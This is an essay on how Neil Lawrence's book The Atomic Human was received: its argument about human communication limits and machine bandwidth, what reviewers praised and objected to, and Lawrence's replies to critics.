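# How Neil Lawrence's "The Atomic Human" was received

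## The book and its argument

*The Atomic Human* (2024), by Neil D. Lawrence, is a book for general readers about what, if anything, separates human intelligence from machine intelligence. Lawrence has worked for more than 25 years on machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data. He spent three years as a director of machine learning at Amazon before returning to academia in 2019. The University of Cambridge (2024) lists him as its DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning. The chair is named after the AI company whose gift funds it, as Lawrence says early in the book.

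Allen Lane, an imprint of Penguin, published *The Atomic Human* in the UK on 6 June 2024 with the subtitle *Understanding Ourselves in the Age of AI*. PublicAffairs published the American edition on 3 September 2024 and changed the subtitle to *What Makes Us Unique in the Age of AI*. The American subtitle presents human uniqueness as a settled fact, while Lawrence poses it as a question in the book. The Penguin paperback followed in the UK on 5 June 2025.

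### The uncuttable part

The title goes back to Democritus, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BCE, who believed that repeatedly cutting a piece of matter would eventually leave something too small to divide. The word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Lawrence applies this idea to people. Every machine that takes over a human task cuts away something that people had regarded as their own. Looms and combine harvesters took physical work, and AI is now taking mental work. Lawrence asks whether anything is left at the end of this, and calls whatever would be left the atomic human.

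Lawrence thinks that part of being human cannot be cut away by machines. He told the University of Cambridge that the cutting stops "around our vulnerabilities and our limitations, not our capabilities". This answer is unusual, because people generally say that a talent such as creativity makes humans special, and then have to worry that a machine will acquire it. Engineers have little reason to build human weaknesses into a machine.

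### The communication gap in numbers

The weakness that matters most to Lawrence's argument is that people can think far more than they can tell one another. He calls this condition locked-in intelligence, after locked-in syndrome, in which a patient stays conscious but can hardly move. His example is Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor-in-chief of the French magazine *Elle*, who could move only his left eyelid after a stroke in 1995. Bauby wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by winking to choose letters from an alphabet grid, four hours a day for ten months.

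Lawrence measures communication in bits so that he can compare Bauby with other people, and people with machines. Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory, defined one bit as what a listener learns from the result of a fair coin toss, and estimated that an average English word holds about twelve. In *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, the text of a talk, Lawrence calculates that Bauby, who needed two minutes for each word, communicated at 6 bits a minute. A typical TEDx speaker says about 160 words a minute, or 1,920 bits, which Lawrence rounds up to 2,000.

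Lawrence has given two figures for how fast machines exchange information. In the book, they exchange 60 billion bits a minute, 30 million times the human rate. In slides for a Cambridge talk with the same title as the book, Lawrence (2025) gives 600 billion, or 300 million times the human rate, and Lawrence (2026) used the same figure at a talk in Bedford in July 2026. The two figures assume different connection speeds. A link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second moves 60 billion bits in a minute, and a link ten times faster moves 600 billion.

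| | Bits a minute | Compared with a person speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Bauby, winking | 6 | about 330 times slower |
| A person speaking | 2,000 | – |
| A machine, in the book | 60 billion | 30 million times faster |
| A machine, in the slides | 600 billion | 300 million times faster |

The human figure is also rough. It counts only words, leaving out faces, gestures and tone of voice. An earlier paper, Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, used 60 bits a second, or 3,600 a minute, as the upper limit for talking or reading. But an error of two or three times in either direction would matter little against a gap of tens of millions.

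A slow channel would not matter much if people had little to send through it. Lawrence therefore sets communication against computation, in a ratio that he calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

Nobody knows how to count thoughts, so Lawrence instead uses the computing power a machine would need to simulate a brain. The 2017 paper estimates this at about 10^18 calculations a second. Dividing that by the roughly 100 bits a second a person can communicate gives a human embodiment factor of about 10^16. A desktop computer of the time performed about 10^10 calculations a second and could send 10^9 bits a second, so its factor was about 10. In the talk, Lawrence makes the same comparison in terms of time, saying that a typical computer would need a couple of minutes to transmit everything it computes in one second, whereas a person would need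 15 billion years.

The estimate of the brain's computing power is much the less certain half of the ratio, and Lawrence's own figures for it disagree. In the 2017 paper, simulating a brain takes about as much power as the world's fifty fastest supercomputers combined. In the book, it takes only the UK Met Office's supercomputer, which was the eleventh fastest in the world when it was new. The slides also appear to contain an error. They give 5 billion years for a speaker and 15 trillion for Bauby, which would make Bauby 3,000 times slower, but the bit rates make him about 330 times slower. The speed Lawrence quotes in the talk for the Met Office machine, 16 billion billion calculations a second, gives about 15 billion and 5 trillion years, so the 5 and the 15 were probably swapped. The comparison still holds, because even if the estimate for the brain were cut by a factor of a thousand,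 the human ratio would be about 10^13, against 10 for the desktop computer. But given these discrepancies, the figures are best read as an illustration of a very large gap, not as measurements.

Lawrence illustrates the gap by comparing a person to a Formula One engine on bicycle wheels. The driver has enormous power but almost no grip, and so must choose carefully when to use that power. He likens a computer to a go-kart, which has a small engine and tyres to match.

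### From the gap to the atomic human

Lawrence then considers how people cope with their limited capacity to communicate. They cannot inspect one another's thoughts, so they guess. He holds that a large part of the brain's activity goes into modelling what other people want, what they already know and how they are likely to react. A speaker with a good enough model of the listener can convey a great deal in very few words. Lawrence asks, for instance, why his research group spends part of a half-hour meeting on the weather and the weekend. He answers that small talk is how the members learn who the others are, which makes the rest of the meeting more effective.

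The best illustration is in the 2017 paper, and Lawrence got it from the playwright Beau Willimon. A man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting silently on the sofa. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she now knows that he knows. They have exchanged almost no information, measured in bits, and the rest of the message depends on what each already understood about the other.

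Reading works in a similar way. Lawrence estimates that the first 8,000 or so words of his book contain about 100,000 bits, which two computers could exchange in under a tenth of a millisecond but a reader would need perhaps twenty minutes to take in. The reader also brings knowledge that Lawrence relies on, such as familiarity with Michelangelo, the *Terminator* films and card games. Shannon deliberately left this kind of context out of his definition of information. Lawrence uses the definition to show how little information people can exchange, then argues that they manage by relying on shared context. He therefore describes human intelligence as social, because each isolated mind depends on a culture it shares with others.

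The same constraint shapes organisations. Jeff Bezos at Amazon and General Eisenhower before the Normandy landings formally had ultimate authority, but each could take in only the information his subordinates had filtered and decide only the questions they brought him. Lawrence calls the way information reaches decision-makers "information topography", and he uses the idea to structure much of the book's military and corporate history.

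He also calls human intelligence embodied, in a slightly unusual sense. He argues in the 2017 paper that an intelligence that could share every thought would hardly be distinct from those it shared with, and would be more like a sensor on a common system. A mind that can share almost nothing is confined to one body, with its own view of the world and a private account of events. *Community Insights*, a summary by Founders at the University of Cambridge of a talk he gave on the book, describes machines as cut off from the world but integrated with other machines, and people as integrated with the world but isolated from one another.

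Lawrence gives two reasons why a machine would not reproduce all this. The first is that it has no need to. If both characters in the hot-drink scene were computers, the scene would make no sense, since one could copy itself onto the other. The second is that people are vulnerable. They die, and so do those close to them, and other people can betray them or ruin their reputation. In an interview with Alex Wilkins of *New Scientist*, which he quotes on his web page for *The Atomic Human*, Lawrence said that human abilities depend on such vulnerabilities and that "machines don't have those limitations baked in and never will".

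Lawrence finished the book after ChatGPT arrived, and he grants in it that large language models can converse like a human. His claim is about what lies behind the conversation. The bandwidth figures leading up to this claim show that people and machines work under very different constraints. They do not show that a machine could never acquire, by some other route, the abilities that people developed to cope with their own constraints. That conclusion depends on his point about vulnerability, which he does not support with numbers.

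### System Zero and the digital oligarchy

Being locked in has the advantage of privacy. People control who they are partly by choosing what to reveal, and in Lawrence's view they lose some of that control when machines hold detailed records about them. This worry is old, and he cites the Harvard law professor Arthur Miller, who warned in 1971 that a twenty-page dossier on every American would fit on less than 5,000 feet of tape.

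System Zero is Lawrence's name for automated systems that use personal data to predict people's choices and narrow what they see. The name plays on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of the mind into System 1, which is fast and largely unconscious, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System Zero sits underneath both. As Lawrence described it in 2017, companies test on millions of users what makes them click on an advertisement or read an article, and their software then shows them more of it. This works without any understanding of people's motives, because people are quite predictable given enough data, and no one has to intend harm. Lawrence objects that such a system matches "what we want, but not what we aspire to". For example, someone who likes agreeable news gets more of it, even if on reflection they would rather hear the other side.

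Lawrence uses the term "digital oligarchy" for the few companies whose power comes from gathering personal data. He was already using it nine years before the book came out, in an article for the *Guardian* and a longer version on his blog, *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy* (Lawrence, 2015). There he compared these companies to the Bank of St George in Genoa, which grew so rich that it financed the emperor Charles V and governed many of the republic's possessions. Lawrence argued that data accumulated from loyalty cards, text messages, card payments, web browsing and social networks now gives companies power, as accumulated capital did for the bank.

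Lawrence rejects the idea of superintelligence, a hypothetical machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He warns instead about System Zero and the digital oligarchy, both of which he thinks already exist.

### Reviews and endorsements

Newspapers and magazines including the *Guardian*, the *Spectator* and *Spiked* reviewed the book, and *Nature* covered it in its column of short book notices. Trade magazines, which booksellers and librarians use to decide what to stock, ran notices of about a paragraph. Researchers and science writers discussed it on blogs and specialist sites, and several prominent people endorsed it.

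An endorsement is a favourable comment written for a book's jacket or publicity. The publisher or author usually asks for it, often from someone they know, and has no reason to print a lukewarm one. A reviewer answers to an editor and is free to say that the book is bad. Lawrence's page does not separate endorsements from reviews. It lists ten comments under the heading "Reviews of The Atomic Human", and only two of them, by Matthew Syed of the *Sunday Times* and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, come from a newspaper. The other eight name no publication. They include comments from the actor and writer Stephen Fry, General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall. Some of the eight had professional links with Lawrence. The economist Diane Coyle is, like Lawrence, a professor at Cambridge, and Jean Innes is listed as chief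 executive of the Alan Turing Institute, which funded a research fellowship of his. Their praise may be sincere, but it is poor evidence of what a reader with no connection to the author would think.

Hachette Book Group, the American publisher, similarly places Hall's endorsement next to a line from Syed's article on its 2024 page for *The Atomic Human*. In that line, Syed states the book's conclusion without saying whether it is right.

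Lawrence keeps a long list of press coverage on his own page. To his credit, it links to critical reviews by Adam Rutherford in the *Guardian*, Brian Clegg on the *Popular Science* book site and Norman Lewis in *Spiked*, and he replies to Rutherford and Clegg at some length. However, the list mixes reviews with interviews and broadcasts, and some items are not independent of one another. For example, an article in the German technology magazine *t3n* reports on the *New Scientist* interview.

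Lawrence's list of coverage leaves out a critical review in Publishers Weekly, the main American trade magazine, which called *The Atomic Human* "muddled". The list does include the magazine's feature on new books about AI. Lawrence may never have seen the review, or may not have thought a single paragraph worth linking to. But authors and publishers have an interest in what they display, so the share of favourable items on such a page is probably higher than the share of favourable reviews.

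## Praise for its account of human limits, and the main objection

Most of the favourable reviewers admired Lawrence's idea that people owe their particular kind of intelligence to their limitations. In *What will remain of us if the machines take over?*, for Engelsberg Ideas, the journalist Bryan Appleyard called Lawrence's faith in an uncuttable human core "paradoxical" because it rests on limitation. The digressions irritated Appleyard at first, but he came to find the case persuasive. He wrote that two computers that meet know everything about each other at once, while two old friends know almost nothing and have to feel their way through talk and observation. That exaggerates, since computers exchange only what their software lets them, but his main point that "the more we strived to communicate, the more complex our minds became" doesn't depend on the exaggeration.

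Matthew Syed wrote in the *Sunday Times* that the locked-in idea had "gripped" him, and he extended it to language and art. His headline described people as locked in by language and freed by music, poetry, painting and love. He thought that people find their "deepest voice" in the struggle against being inarticulate. On this view, the limit on how many bits per minute people can communicate is a reason to make art.

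Clegg gave the book four stars out of five and was more interested in the engineering. He wrote that people have great processing power but a narrow channel, while AI systems can absorb vast amounts of data from the internet but cannot use context as people do. He called this distinction crucial and said, "I've never seen it put better". Andrew Robinson, in a one-paragraph notice in *Nature*, found the book "demanding but fascinating". Adam Rutherford praised its "admirable central humanist message" in a line from the *Guardian* that Penguin quotes.

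Stuart Jeffries, in The Spectator's *AI is both liberating and enslaving us* (2024), discussed a practical side of the idea, that slowness can be useful. He began with Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The car's software classified the bicycle as travelling along the road, and the car changed course to avoid it and hit her. Lawrence argues that a human driver would have slowed down, because people respond to uncertainty by delaying. The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the person in the driver's seat was, by Jeffries's own account, watching a talent show on her phone, and because engineers can program a car to brake when it cannot tell what is ahead.

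### Cho on uncertainty

The most detailed praise came from Kyunghyun Cho, another machine learning researcher, in *The Atomic Human by Neil Lawrence*, a post on his website. Cho was inclined to like the book before he read it. In January 2013, at Aalto University in Finland, he had heard Lawrence lecture on Gaussian process latent variable models, a probabilistic method for finding simple structure in complicated data. Cho thought the explanation was beautiful, though he now suspects the method differs little from the alternatives.

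Cho also liked that Lawrence came to AI from oil rigs, with problems to solve, when so many leading researchers came to it from science fiction. Cho never cared for science fiction either, and he thinks this may be why he enjoyed the book more than other popular books on AI. He points out that he pre-ordered his copy and that Lawrence did not pay him. His review is therefore independent of the publisher, but he already shared Lawrence's outlook.

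Cho sees uncertainty as the theme that connects the book's history, biology and computing. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. This intelligence became known as Laplace's demon. Lawrence writes in his 2017 paper that the demon would need a perfect model of the world, complete data, and enough computing power to work out what follows. Nobody has these, and Laplace described the demon only to explain why people need probability instead.

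Cho calls the uncertainty that remains "laplace's goblins". (He credits the phrase to Lawrence, though the passage the Spectator quotes from the book refers to a gremlin.) In his reading, intelligence develops to cope with this uncertainty, and several of the book's contrasts follow from that. Animals need both reflexes for when there is no time to think and reflection for when there is. Organisations divide into planners and doers. Cho also traces trust to this uncertainty, presumably because someone who could calculate exactly what a colleague would do would not need to trust them. His examples of the uncertainty include Rommel, the German commander in Normandy, who went home on leave just before the Allies landed.

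This reading gives the book a broader foundation than bandwidth does and accounts for chapters that have little to do with bandwidth. However, it does not separate people from machines, because machines also have to act on incomplete information. In Lawrence's own description of Amazon, for example, the company must promise a customer a delivery date before the product page finishes loading, and its computers work out how to keep the promise only afterwards. A full plan for every customer and every product would cover 10 quadrillion possible deliveries, so the system makes a guess and keeps revising it until the parcel arrives. Lawrence calls this second-guessing, the word he also uses for what people do with one another. Elsewhere in the book, in a line that Appleyard quotes, he writes that "machines only work because we take away uncertainty". That is true of a server in a protected room,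 but much less true of Amazon's forecasts.

Cho, who doubts that an absolute level of intelligence means anything, also valued the book for asking instead how people should relate to "human-analogue machines", which imitate human behaviour. People are tempted to treat such a machine as a person, although it does not see them in the same way. Lawrence asks how many of their decisions they should hand to something that has no body like theirs and will not weigh the consequences as they would. Cho liked the fact that Lawrence, unlike many others, poses such questions and "does not impose his own answers". But Lawrence does give a fairly firm answer to the question of how people and machines should relate. In a passage that the Spectator quotes, he says of tools that "that's all the computer ever should be".

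### Lewis's objection

Norman Lewis, in *Will AI redefine what it means to be human?*, written for the online magazine *Spiked*, attacked the very idea that these reviewers admired. Lewis, a writer and visiting research fellow at MCC Brussels, found the book engaging and agreed with a good deal of it, including its defence of human agency. His quarrel was with defining people by their limits. The argument runs as follows:

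1. People constantly overcome their biological constraints by making tools. They did not grow wings, so they built machines that fly.
2. Limited bandwidth is another such constraint, and by creating AI people are beginning to overcome it. Lewis finds it curious that Lawrence does not address this.
3. What defines people is therefore their ability to break free of limits, which no computer could ever do in the same way.
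4. A book that defines people by their limits reflects a "diminished view of personhood", which Lewis considers widespread in this century.

The point about tools is true, and Lawrence agrees with it. In his first chapter, he makes the ways people get past being locked in central to his idea of the atomic human. He also describes printing there as removing a blockage, which let ideas spread more easily between places and generations. Lewis is wrong if he means that Lawrence overlooked how people get round their limits.

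The claim that AI relieves limited bandwidth is more doubtful. Lawrence's bottleneck is the rate at which a person can speak, listen or read, and AI has not changed that rate. A chatbot can summarize a long report in a page, so that a reader gets more use out of the same few thousand bits, but the chatbot then determines what to leave out. Printing similarly multiplied the copies of a book without making anyone read faster. When Lawrence says that AI is unblocking a bottleneck, he means the bottleneck of human choices, which machines unblock by making the choices themselves.

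A device that passed thoughts directly from one brain to another would fit Lewis's claim much better and show where Lewis and Lawrence really disagree. Lewis would presumably count it as one more constraint overcome, but Lawrence thinks that minds able to share everything would hardly be separate minds. In a passage of the book that the Spectator quotes, he warns against "believing that the machine would allow us to transcend our humanity".

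Lewis's remark about computers also needs qualification. As Lawrence notes, engineers used each generation of machines to build the next, so the limits of computers have also changed quickly. Lewis could reply that people made those changes.

The weakest part of the objection is Lewis's charge that the book takes a diminished view of the person. He bases it on little more than the book's emphasis on limits, and it fits poorly with his own remark that Lawrence defends the "uniqueness and beauty of human intelligence". Syed found in the same emphasis a reason to think more highly of people.

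### Whether a limit can define the people who get round it

Lawrence's best reply to Lewis is in the 2017 paper, published seven years before Lewis wrote. There he suggests that people's limited channels for communication are "arguably the driver of much that is beautiful in our society", including culture and the sense of individual identity. He compares the hot drink in Willimon's scene to a parity check, a single bit that a computer sends to confirm that a message has arrived intact. His other example is a six-word story, often credited to Hemingway, that consists only of an advertisement for unworn baby shoes, so the reader has to supply everything else.

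Trust fits the same pattern, because people cannot inspect one another's motives and so reveal more to those they trust. In *AGI*, an episode of John Koetsier's podcast, Lawrence described people as "collaborating without communicating". For example, someone who knows a friend well can bring the right coffee without asking. He added that some people do try to use their scarce bandwidth to tell each other everything, which he called "micromanagement".

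If this is right, flight is a poor comparison. An aeroplane makes up for people's lack of wings so completely that passengers can forget they have none, but people still rely on language and trust in ways that make sense only if they have no direct access to one another's minds.

The reply is incomplete, though, because scarce communication cannot be the whole explanation. Lawrence admits that he is speculating, and he says in the same paper that other animals face the constraint too. Chimpanzees can share even less of what is in their heads than people can, yet they have no literature. People must also have had an unusual ability to find ways around the constraint, which is close to what Lewis says makes them human.

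Lewis and Lawrence disagree partly because they compare people with different things. Lewis compares them with other animals, which are locked in too, and says people stand out for what they have built to get round the problem. Lawrence is more interested in the comparison with computers, which exchange data easily, and in which people stand out for having the problem at all. The two are close on most other points. Both regard human intelligence as social and passed on through culture, and both want people to stay in charge of their machines.

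They disagree about what it means to define someone. If a definition should explain how people came to think as they do, it should include their limits, just as an account of the sonnet includes its fourteen lines, however cleverly the poet works within them. If it should pick out what is most admirable in people, Lewis is right to put overcoming those limits first. Lawrence invites this second reading by writing that the atomic human "is defined by our limitations". Lewis would have had little to object to if Lawrence had written "by our limitations and what we made of them".

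### Vulnerability and performance

What human vulnerability implies about machines is a separate question. In 2017 Lawrence asked whether the hot-drink scene would feel spooky or comforting if a digital assistant had made the drink. Even with the same drink and the same timing, the scene would lose most of its force, because the assistant has never lost anyone. In this example, the machine differs in kind from a person even though it does exactly what the person did.

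In notes for a talk at the Bank of Italy in February 2026, Lawrence's examples of the atomic human are a nurse who spends a few extra minutes making a patient comfortable and a bus driver who waits for a pensioner to cross the road. The nurse's extra minutes matter partly because nurses have so little time, whereas a machine's attention involves no such sacrifice. Lawrence writes that AI cannot replace the atomic human for economic and social reasons, "not because of technical limitations". He even accepts that machines may automate any measurable human ability.

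Yet the same notes contain a stronger claim, that human judgement and sense of context remain essential "precisely because these qualities cannot be automated". That sounds like a technical limitation, and it does not follow from vulnerability. Even if people learned judgement by living with the risk of death and disgrace, a machine might learn it from the enormous written record of people who ran those risks. Lewis's example of flight is more useful here, since aircraft fly without feathers.

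Lawrence himself gives a cautionary example. In 2017 he belonged to a Royal Society working group that surveyed the British public about machine learning. People could see uses for it in health, transport and even policing, but saw no point in machines that painted or wrote poetry, which they considered fundamentally human activities. Lawrence observes that machines then made unquestionable progress in that area.

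Lawrence also does not separate the two claims when he discusses Eisenhower's decision to launch the Normandy landings. Eisenhower knew that he could be wrong, with dreadful consequences for thousands of soldiers, and Lawrence concludes that such judgements "remained firmly the preserve of the human". This could mean that having so much at stake improved Eisenhower's judgement. It may have, but a more accurate computer forecast of the weather in the Channel would have been useful whether or not the computer had anything at stake.

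It could also mean that somebody had to answer for the decision. The summary of *Skin in the game*, an Hg podcast episode with Lawrence, attributes to him the view that accountability requires a personal stake, so machines can never stand behind a decision as people must. This reading is much easier to defend, but it still allows machines a large role in decisions. A general could take a computer's advice on every point and still be the one who answers for the result.

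Clegg thought "god of the gaps" would have been a better image for the book than the atom. The phrase describes a God whom believers use to explain whatever science has not yet explained, and whose role therefore shrinks as science advances. Clegg's image fits human abilities better than the atom does, because machines keep matching more of them. It fits accountability and grief less well, because getting better at its tasks doesn't bring a machine closer to having either.

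## Criticism of its structure and its choice of examples

Clegg admired the bandwidth argument as much as any reviewer, but he was exasperated by how Lawrence had organized the book. He called it "a real curate's egg", meaning good in parts, and blamed the bad parts on length and lack of structure. He could have coped with the length, but he found it "hugely irritating" that Lawrence keeps returning to the end of the Second World War and to his own years at Amazon, with scattered references to nearly everything else in between. Lawrence writes that a former colleague discovered at Facebook that the work called for a tapestry, not a patchwork quilt. Clegg responded, "This is no tapestry". He thought the book was to popular science what a James Joyce novel is to a readable one, and that it "cries out for some imposition of order".

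One of the stories he liked was too short. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was a forerunner of AI. Lawrence writes that it collapsed because somebody made up a lie to turn its founder, Norbert Wiener, against his colleague Warren McCulloch, but he doesn't say who or why. It is odd to leave out the interesting part in a 448-page book with room for a great many other stories.

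Clegg also questioned the book's use of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data, as an example. He wrote that readers would think the firm had been very good at predicting personality from the posts people liked. He cited David Sumpter's book *Outnumbered*, which reports that the method was useless for almost every trait. Clegg called this a "small moan", but it affects Lawrence's argument more directly than the digressions do, because the warning about System Zero depends on machines being able to predict people. The objection weakens that warning only to a limited extent, since a system can learn what people click on without knowing whether they are neurotic or agreeable.

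The Publishers Weekly reviewer was harsher, complaining of "convoluted analogies" and of tangents whose relevance to AI was "oblique at best", including the invention of calculus, the fly-ball mechanism on steam engines, Kahneman's theories and the way the European squid propels itself. Some of these are easy to defend. System Zero takes its name from Kahneman's two systems. The fly-ball mechanism, or centrifugal governor, which James Watt developed in 1788, let a steam engine regulate its own steam, and Lawrence writes that with it "the machine gained awareness of its own state". An early machine that responds to its own condition is relevant to a history of AI, even if Lawrence's description might seem a bit of a stretch, as Appleyard thought. The squid probably belongs to the book's discussion of reflexes, because squid escape danger by a very fast reflex that shoots water out behind them,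 but readers shouldn't have to guess the connection.

The same reviewer thought that Lawrence described Eisenhower's problems before the Normandy landings at length but barely developed the comparison with AI, which left the claim that computers lack Eisenhower's "judgement" rather nebulous. This criticism is about half right. The story has a clear purpose at the start of the second chapter. The Allies could not hide a million men in Hampshire, so they invented another army in Kent, with rubber tanks, plywood planes and lorries broadcasting fake radio chatter. Lawrence compares this to covering the noise of a party by playing louder music somewhere else. Meanwhile his grandfather Fred, an army engineer stationed at Aldershot, knew nothing about any of this and mainly wanted to eat and go home to his family. The contrast between Fred and Eisenhower makes the idea of an information topography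 easy to grasp. But it explains how people organise themselves, and Lawrence is much vaguer about what a computer would have lacked in Eisenhower's place.

### The 2006 drug trial

The chapter that Publishers Weekly found "particularly baffling" is about a clinical trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men received infusions of TGN1412, an antibody that the company TeGenero was developing to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It acted on T cells, white blood cells that help to fight infection. A T cell normally responds when one receptor on its surface recognises a target and a second, called CD28, adds a supporting signal. According to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, a medical review, TGN1412 sent such a strong signal through CD28 that the cells needed only a background level of signal from the first receptor. They released large amounts of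 cytokines, the molecules that immune cells use as messages. All six men were in intensive care within 16 hours. They survived, but one lost fingers and toes.

The drug was not contaminated. The British laboratory NIBSC tested the remaining drug and found it identical to the material that had seemed safe in animals. The animal results had misled the researchers. According to *TGN1412: From Discovery to Disaster*, the monkeys had released small amounts of cytokines, which should have made the researchers more cautious, and the company had not done enough tests on human cells. It had also set the first human dose as a fraction of the dose that appeared harmless in animals, which is sensible only if people and monkeys respond alike. The scientific explanation took another six years.

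According to the Publishers Weekly summary, Lawrence uses the trial to argue that the volunteers should have trusted the doctors less, and that people should likewise be wary of algorithms they do not understand. If that is his point, it doesn't need the trial, and the trial doesn't support it very well. According to NIBSC's *TGN1412 10 years on* (2016), volunteers feel safe because they know that researchers have done exhaustive checks and identified all the known risks. The researchers in this trial had done checks, but they did not understand the danger either. A more suspicious volunteer could have stayed at home, but would have had no way to tell this trial from the many that go well. Telling people to be wary of algorithms also doesn't help them decide which ones to distrust.

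The trial would support a more useful argument: a product can pass its tests and still fail when it is used under different conditions, and those who run and regulate the tests are best placed to address that. After Northwick Park, a group of experts under Sir Gordon Duff investigated. According to *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody research, the group's recommendations had a considerable effect on later first-in-human trials. The equivalent for software would be outside testing and release to a few users at a time.

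Lawrence probably had another reason for choosing the trial. In his first chapter, he describes the immune system as a "distributed intelligence" that makes decisions all over the body, mostly without the person's awareness, and introduces cytokines as its messengers. The trial is a dramatic case of that intelligence responding to a false signal, so it fits his view that the human mind is only one of many kinds of intelligence. This makes the choice less baffling than the reviewer thought, but readers have to remember the cytokines from the first chapter to see the connection.

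### The same habit, seen by admirers

Appleyard seems to have had the same chapter in mind when he described the book's "fanatical degree of digression". He wrote that he was just grasping the importance of T cells and cytokine storms when the book moved to the Battle of Kursk in 1943. He advised readers to stick with Lawrence because "it all makes sense in the end".

Cho ended his very favourable review by warning that the book is not easy to read. In his view, Lawrence connects his topics so closely that a reader who daydreams for a moment has to go back several paragraphs or even pages. Cho admitted that he had not paid full attention himself and would have to reread the book a few times. He is an expert in the field and already knew much of the history, so a newcomer will presumably get lost more often.

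Other readers enjoyed the stories. Lewis, who rejected the book's main idea, liked its "rich analogies and examples drawn from history". A reviewer on Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, called the book "dense" and said that anyone who read it would be a great addition to a pub quiz team. One fact the reviewer picked out was that Britain's best defence against the V-2 rocket was a false story that the rockets were flying too far, which led the Germans to adjust them so that they fell short. The reviewer presented this as an entertaining fact and did not connect it with AI. The V-2 story also makes much the same point about false information as the story of the rubber tanks in Kent, which gives some support to Clegg's view that the book is too long.

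The critics did not misread the book, since sympathetic readers noticed the same thing and differed mainly in how much of it they would tolerate.

### Lawrence's reply to Clegg

Lawrence was unsure whether to take the Joyce comparison as a compliment. He agreed that he mixes many stories together but said the choice and the mix were "very purposeful". The style reflects who he is, which he felt was important given the book's theme. He also wanted readers to contribute their own thinking. A popular science book normally tells people how something works, and he thinks that suits a subject scientists understand well, such as how stars form. But AI is so closely tied to human life that its effects are hard to predict, so he preferred to give readers the confidence to get involved.

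Lawrence expanded on this in a July 2024 email interview with Clegg, published as *Neil Lawrence – Atomic Human interview*. He said he had wanted to speak to people from different backgrounds in a way that "didn't preach or tell". He called the book "an edited version of me" and said it was more coherent and less polemical than he is.

Lawrence's account of small talk suggests a better defence of his personal stories than the one he gave. The stories about his grandfather and about building a survival shelter with Jeff Bezos show readers who is speaking, as chat about the weekend does at the start of a meeting. But an author can't see when readers are lost, as a speaker in a meeting can, and so has to guide them with signposts.

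The argument from uncertainty is weaker. It is a good reason not to make forecasts, and it convinced Cho, who was glad that Lawrence had not imposed answers. But most of the stories are about Normandy, steam engines and a drug trial, not the future of AI. Historians and scientists understand these subjects well enough that, by his own rule, Lawrence could explain them plainly. Telling readers what a story is for also doesn't prevent them from disagreeing with it. If anything, it helps, because readers who can't follow the argument can't contribute to it.

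Lawrence does this well in the interview. When Clegg asked about driverless cars, Lawrence described a colleague's ride in one made by the company Wayve. The car struggled to drop the colleague off because it could not find a legal place to stop. Lawrence suspects that most taxi drivers would have parked illegally, and that people tolerate this from a human because the human shares the risks of living in society. A machine doesn't share those risks, so he thinks people will never indulge it in the same way. The story takes one paragraph, its point is clear, and readers can still make up their own minds. Clegg was asking for more of this. In his reply, Lawrence explains why he relied on stories, but not why he left them in such a difficult order.

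### Famous men

Adam Rutherford, a geneticist and broadcaster, objected to the choice of people in the book's stories in a June 2024 *Guardian* review, which Athene Donald quotes in *Atomic Human – or Atomic Man?* (2025). Rutherford complained that a chapter called "Enlightenment" moves from "Great Man classic tales" of Newton, Churchill and Hawking, through Blake, Michelangelo, Lewis Carroll and Bertrand Russell, to Elon Musk. He counted 15 women in the index, or 16 with the goddess Hera, and two groups of anonymous women, and noted that Winnie-the-Pooh gets 17 mentions.

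The joke is good, but the comparison is loose because it compares the number of different women with the number of times one bear appears. A count of the men would have been more telling. In the prologue and first chapter, Lawrence names more than twenty real men and one woman, Beyoncé, who appears with the actor Tom Hiddleston in a remark about how hard it is to define beauty. He does refer to the atomic human as "her". On that sample, Rutherford was right about the imbalance, and it is worse than the joke suggests.

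Lawrence conceded part of this. He was sure Rutherford was right that he could have done more to include diverse voices, but thought the book had a little more diversity than a scan of the index would show. He suspected that a slightly misleading line in the press release had provoked the criticism, and accepted some blame for that too, since he had approved it. He was less apologetic about the Terminator, which Rutherford had criticised him for bringing up in his first line. Lawrence pointed out that Rutherford's review did the same. He said that they both think the image unhelpful and that the book explains why people use it. According to the book, people tend to picture any unfamiliar intelligence as having a body, as Michelangelo did with God. But Lawrence gives this explanation some pages after he introduces the film, so here too the order of his material seems to have made a reader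 impatient.

The publisher's page mentions neither complaint. Penguin quotes Rutherford only on the book's "novel insight" and its humanist message. It also shortens the verdict in *Nature*, "demanding but fascinating", to "fascinating debut book", dropping the one word that would have warned readers about the style. Publishers routinely quote reviews selectively like this.

Donald, a Cambridge physicist who has written a good deal about women in science and knows Lawrence slightly, found the meandering stories frustrating. She granted that they all had a point but felt that the characters sometimes obscured more than they helped. She had noticed Winnie-the-Pooh among them, but admitted that she had not noticed how few were women until she read Rutherford. She put this down to conditioning and suspected that Lawrence had missed it for the same reason. Clegg, Appleyard, Cho and Lewis do not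 mention the small number of women either.

Lawrence's method may have made the problem worse. He relies on what readers already know, and the historical figures most readers know are men. This only partly excuses him, because Bauby and Fred are among his best examples even though few English-speaking readers would have heard of Bauby and none had heard of Fred.

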